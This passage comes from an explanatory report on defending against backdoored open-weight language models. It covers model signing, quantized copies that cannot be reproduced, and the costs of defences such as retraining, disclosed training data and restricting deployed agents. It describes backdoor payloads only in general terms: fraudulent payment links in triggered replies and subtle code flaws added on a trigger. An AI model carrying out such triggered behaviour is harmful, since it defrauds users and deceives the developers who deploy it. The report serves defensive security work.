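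Tools for signing models already exist. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a program, developed with NVIDIA and others, that signs and verifies models. IBM signs models in its Granite family and tells downloaders which IBM identity to expect in the signature.

Checking the signer's identity matters as much as checking the hashes, because a re-uploader can alter a model and sign the altered copy under their own name, and the signature will be valid. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a signature shows that someone logged in under a certain identity signed the files at a certain time, but not that the files are good, that the signer is trustworthy, or that no one had stolen the account.

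| Who planted the backdoor | What a developer sees when checking the signature |
|---|---|
| A stranger who altered a signed model and left the old signature | The check fails |
| A stranger who signed the altered copy under a similar name | A valid signature from the wrong identity |
| A thief who took over the publisher's account | A valid signature from the right identity |
| Someone who slipped poisoned documents into the training data | A valid signature from the right identity |
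| The publisher, or an insider who altered the weights before signing | A valid signature from the right identity |

In the last three cases, the signature proves that the developer has exactly the compromised model. If an account was stolen, its real owner can later notice signatures they didn't make, because Sigstore records signatures in a public log. Google (2025) claims that signing could prevent most of the compromises in its diagram of the model supply chain. That is plausible for tampering between steps, but not for a backdoor that was in the model when the publisher first signed it.

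In December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training tools that it built with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Shared tests of this kind can show whether a model follows harmful requests, but they can't reveal a backdoor's payload unless they include its trigger.

### Signed originals and unsigned copies

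Many people run copies of a model that a third party has compressed, and the publisher's signature doesn't cover these copies. In principle, anyone could check such a copy by compressing the signed original in the same way and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. None of the 198 they could assess contained enough information to repeat the compression exactly.

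This doesn't suggest the copies are malicious. GGUF has no field for recording the computer and software that did the compressing, and slight differences in rounding on another machine change the output. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the main compressed files from the published information alone. After working out two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another.

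Developers who verify the original model and compress it themselves avoid the risk that someone else tampered with the compressed copy. Compression will still reproduce any backdoor in the original, and it can activate a dormant payload, so they should test both the original and the compressed model.

### The other options, by cost

Signature checks and defensive backdoors leave a developer exposed to a compromised publisher, so three further options are worth comparing.

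| Option | Main cost | Effect if the publisher's own release is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Check the signature | Minutes | None |
| Plant a defensive backdoor and train it away | Two more rounds of fine-tuning, plus tests for damage | Probably weakens the backdoor, without confirmation |
| Limit what the deployed model may do | Engineering time and some lost convenience | Blocks some payloads, whether or not the backdoor survives |
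| Choose only models with disclosed training data | Far fewer models to choose from | Helps if the poison is in the data and the publisher is honest |
| Restart from a more trusted base | All the fine-tuning and testing again, perhaps with a weaker model | Removes the backdoor, if the new base is clean and unrelated |

**Restarting** from a new base model is the only one of these that reliably gets rid of a backdoor, because the new model's weights don't contain the planted change. It may be affordable for a small model, since the developer already has the training data and Huang and colleagues ran each of their fine-tuning jobs on a single graphics processor. It would cost much more for a company that has done large-scale RL, as Cursor did. Leaving open-weight models altogether would also cost money. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports the bank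 Revolut's claim that its coding costs fell by 90% when 2,000 engineers moved from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Moving back would presumably undo much of that saving.

The new base must also be unrelated to the old one, and its name doesn't always show whether it is. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* points out that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models have Qwen base weights in their lineage. A developer who moved from Qwen to one of these would still depend on Alibaba's training. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named a base model. Some of the rest have no base model, but others may have one and not mention it.

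**Disclosed training data** would help most against poisoned documents. Outside researchers could search the data, and once a trigger was known, the publisher could find its source and retrain. Searching without knowing the trigger is much harder. If 250 of a model's billion training documents were malicious, researchers would be looking for one document in every four million. A dishonest publisher could also leave the malicious examples out of the published data or edit the weights directly. Checking for either would require retraining the model from scratch.

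The requirement would also exclude most models, since only 7.1% of those studied in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* listed any training datasets. Large customers could ask publishers to disclose more, and OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, plans to add training-data sources to its format for signed models. A signature would then show who made a claim about the data, but not whether the claim was true.

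A developer can **limit the deployed model** without determining whether it has a backdoor. In the e-mail example, the payload is a link to a fraudulent payment page. If the software around the model deletes every link that doesn't lead to the company's own site, the attack fails, even though the model still writes the fraudulent link in 24% of triggered replies. For an agent, the developer can keep passwords out of its reach, allow connections only to approved addresses, and require a person to approve payments to new recipients. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance also recommends controls that a company can update quickly, including access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight.

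These limits are easier to justify than retraining from scratch. In the earlier illustration, the developer's expected loss from a backdoor was only $100, too little to justify retraining. But restrictions on an agent also protect against its ordinary mistakes and against malicious instructions in web pages, so the risk of a backdoor doesn't have to justify their whole cost.

Controls that block a backdoor's payload work best when the payload is an action that software can recognise. A subtle security flaw that a coding model adds when it sees the trigger is harder to block, because the developer deployed the model to write code. Catching the flaw depends on code review, and a reviewer may take it for an honest mistake.
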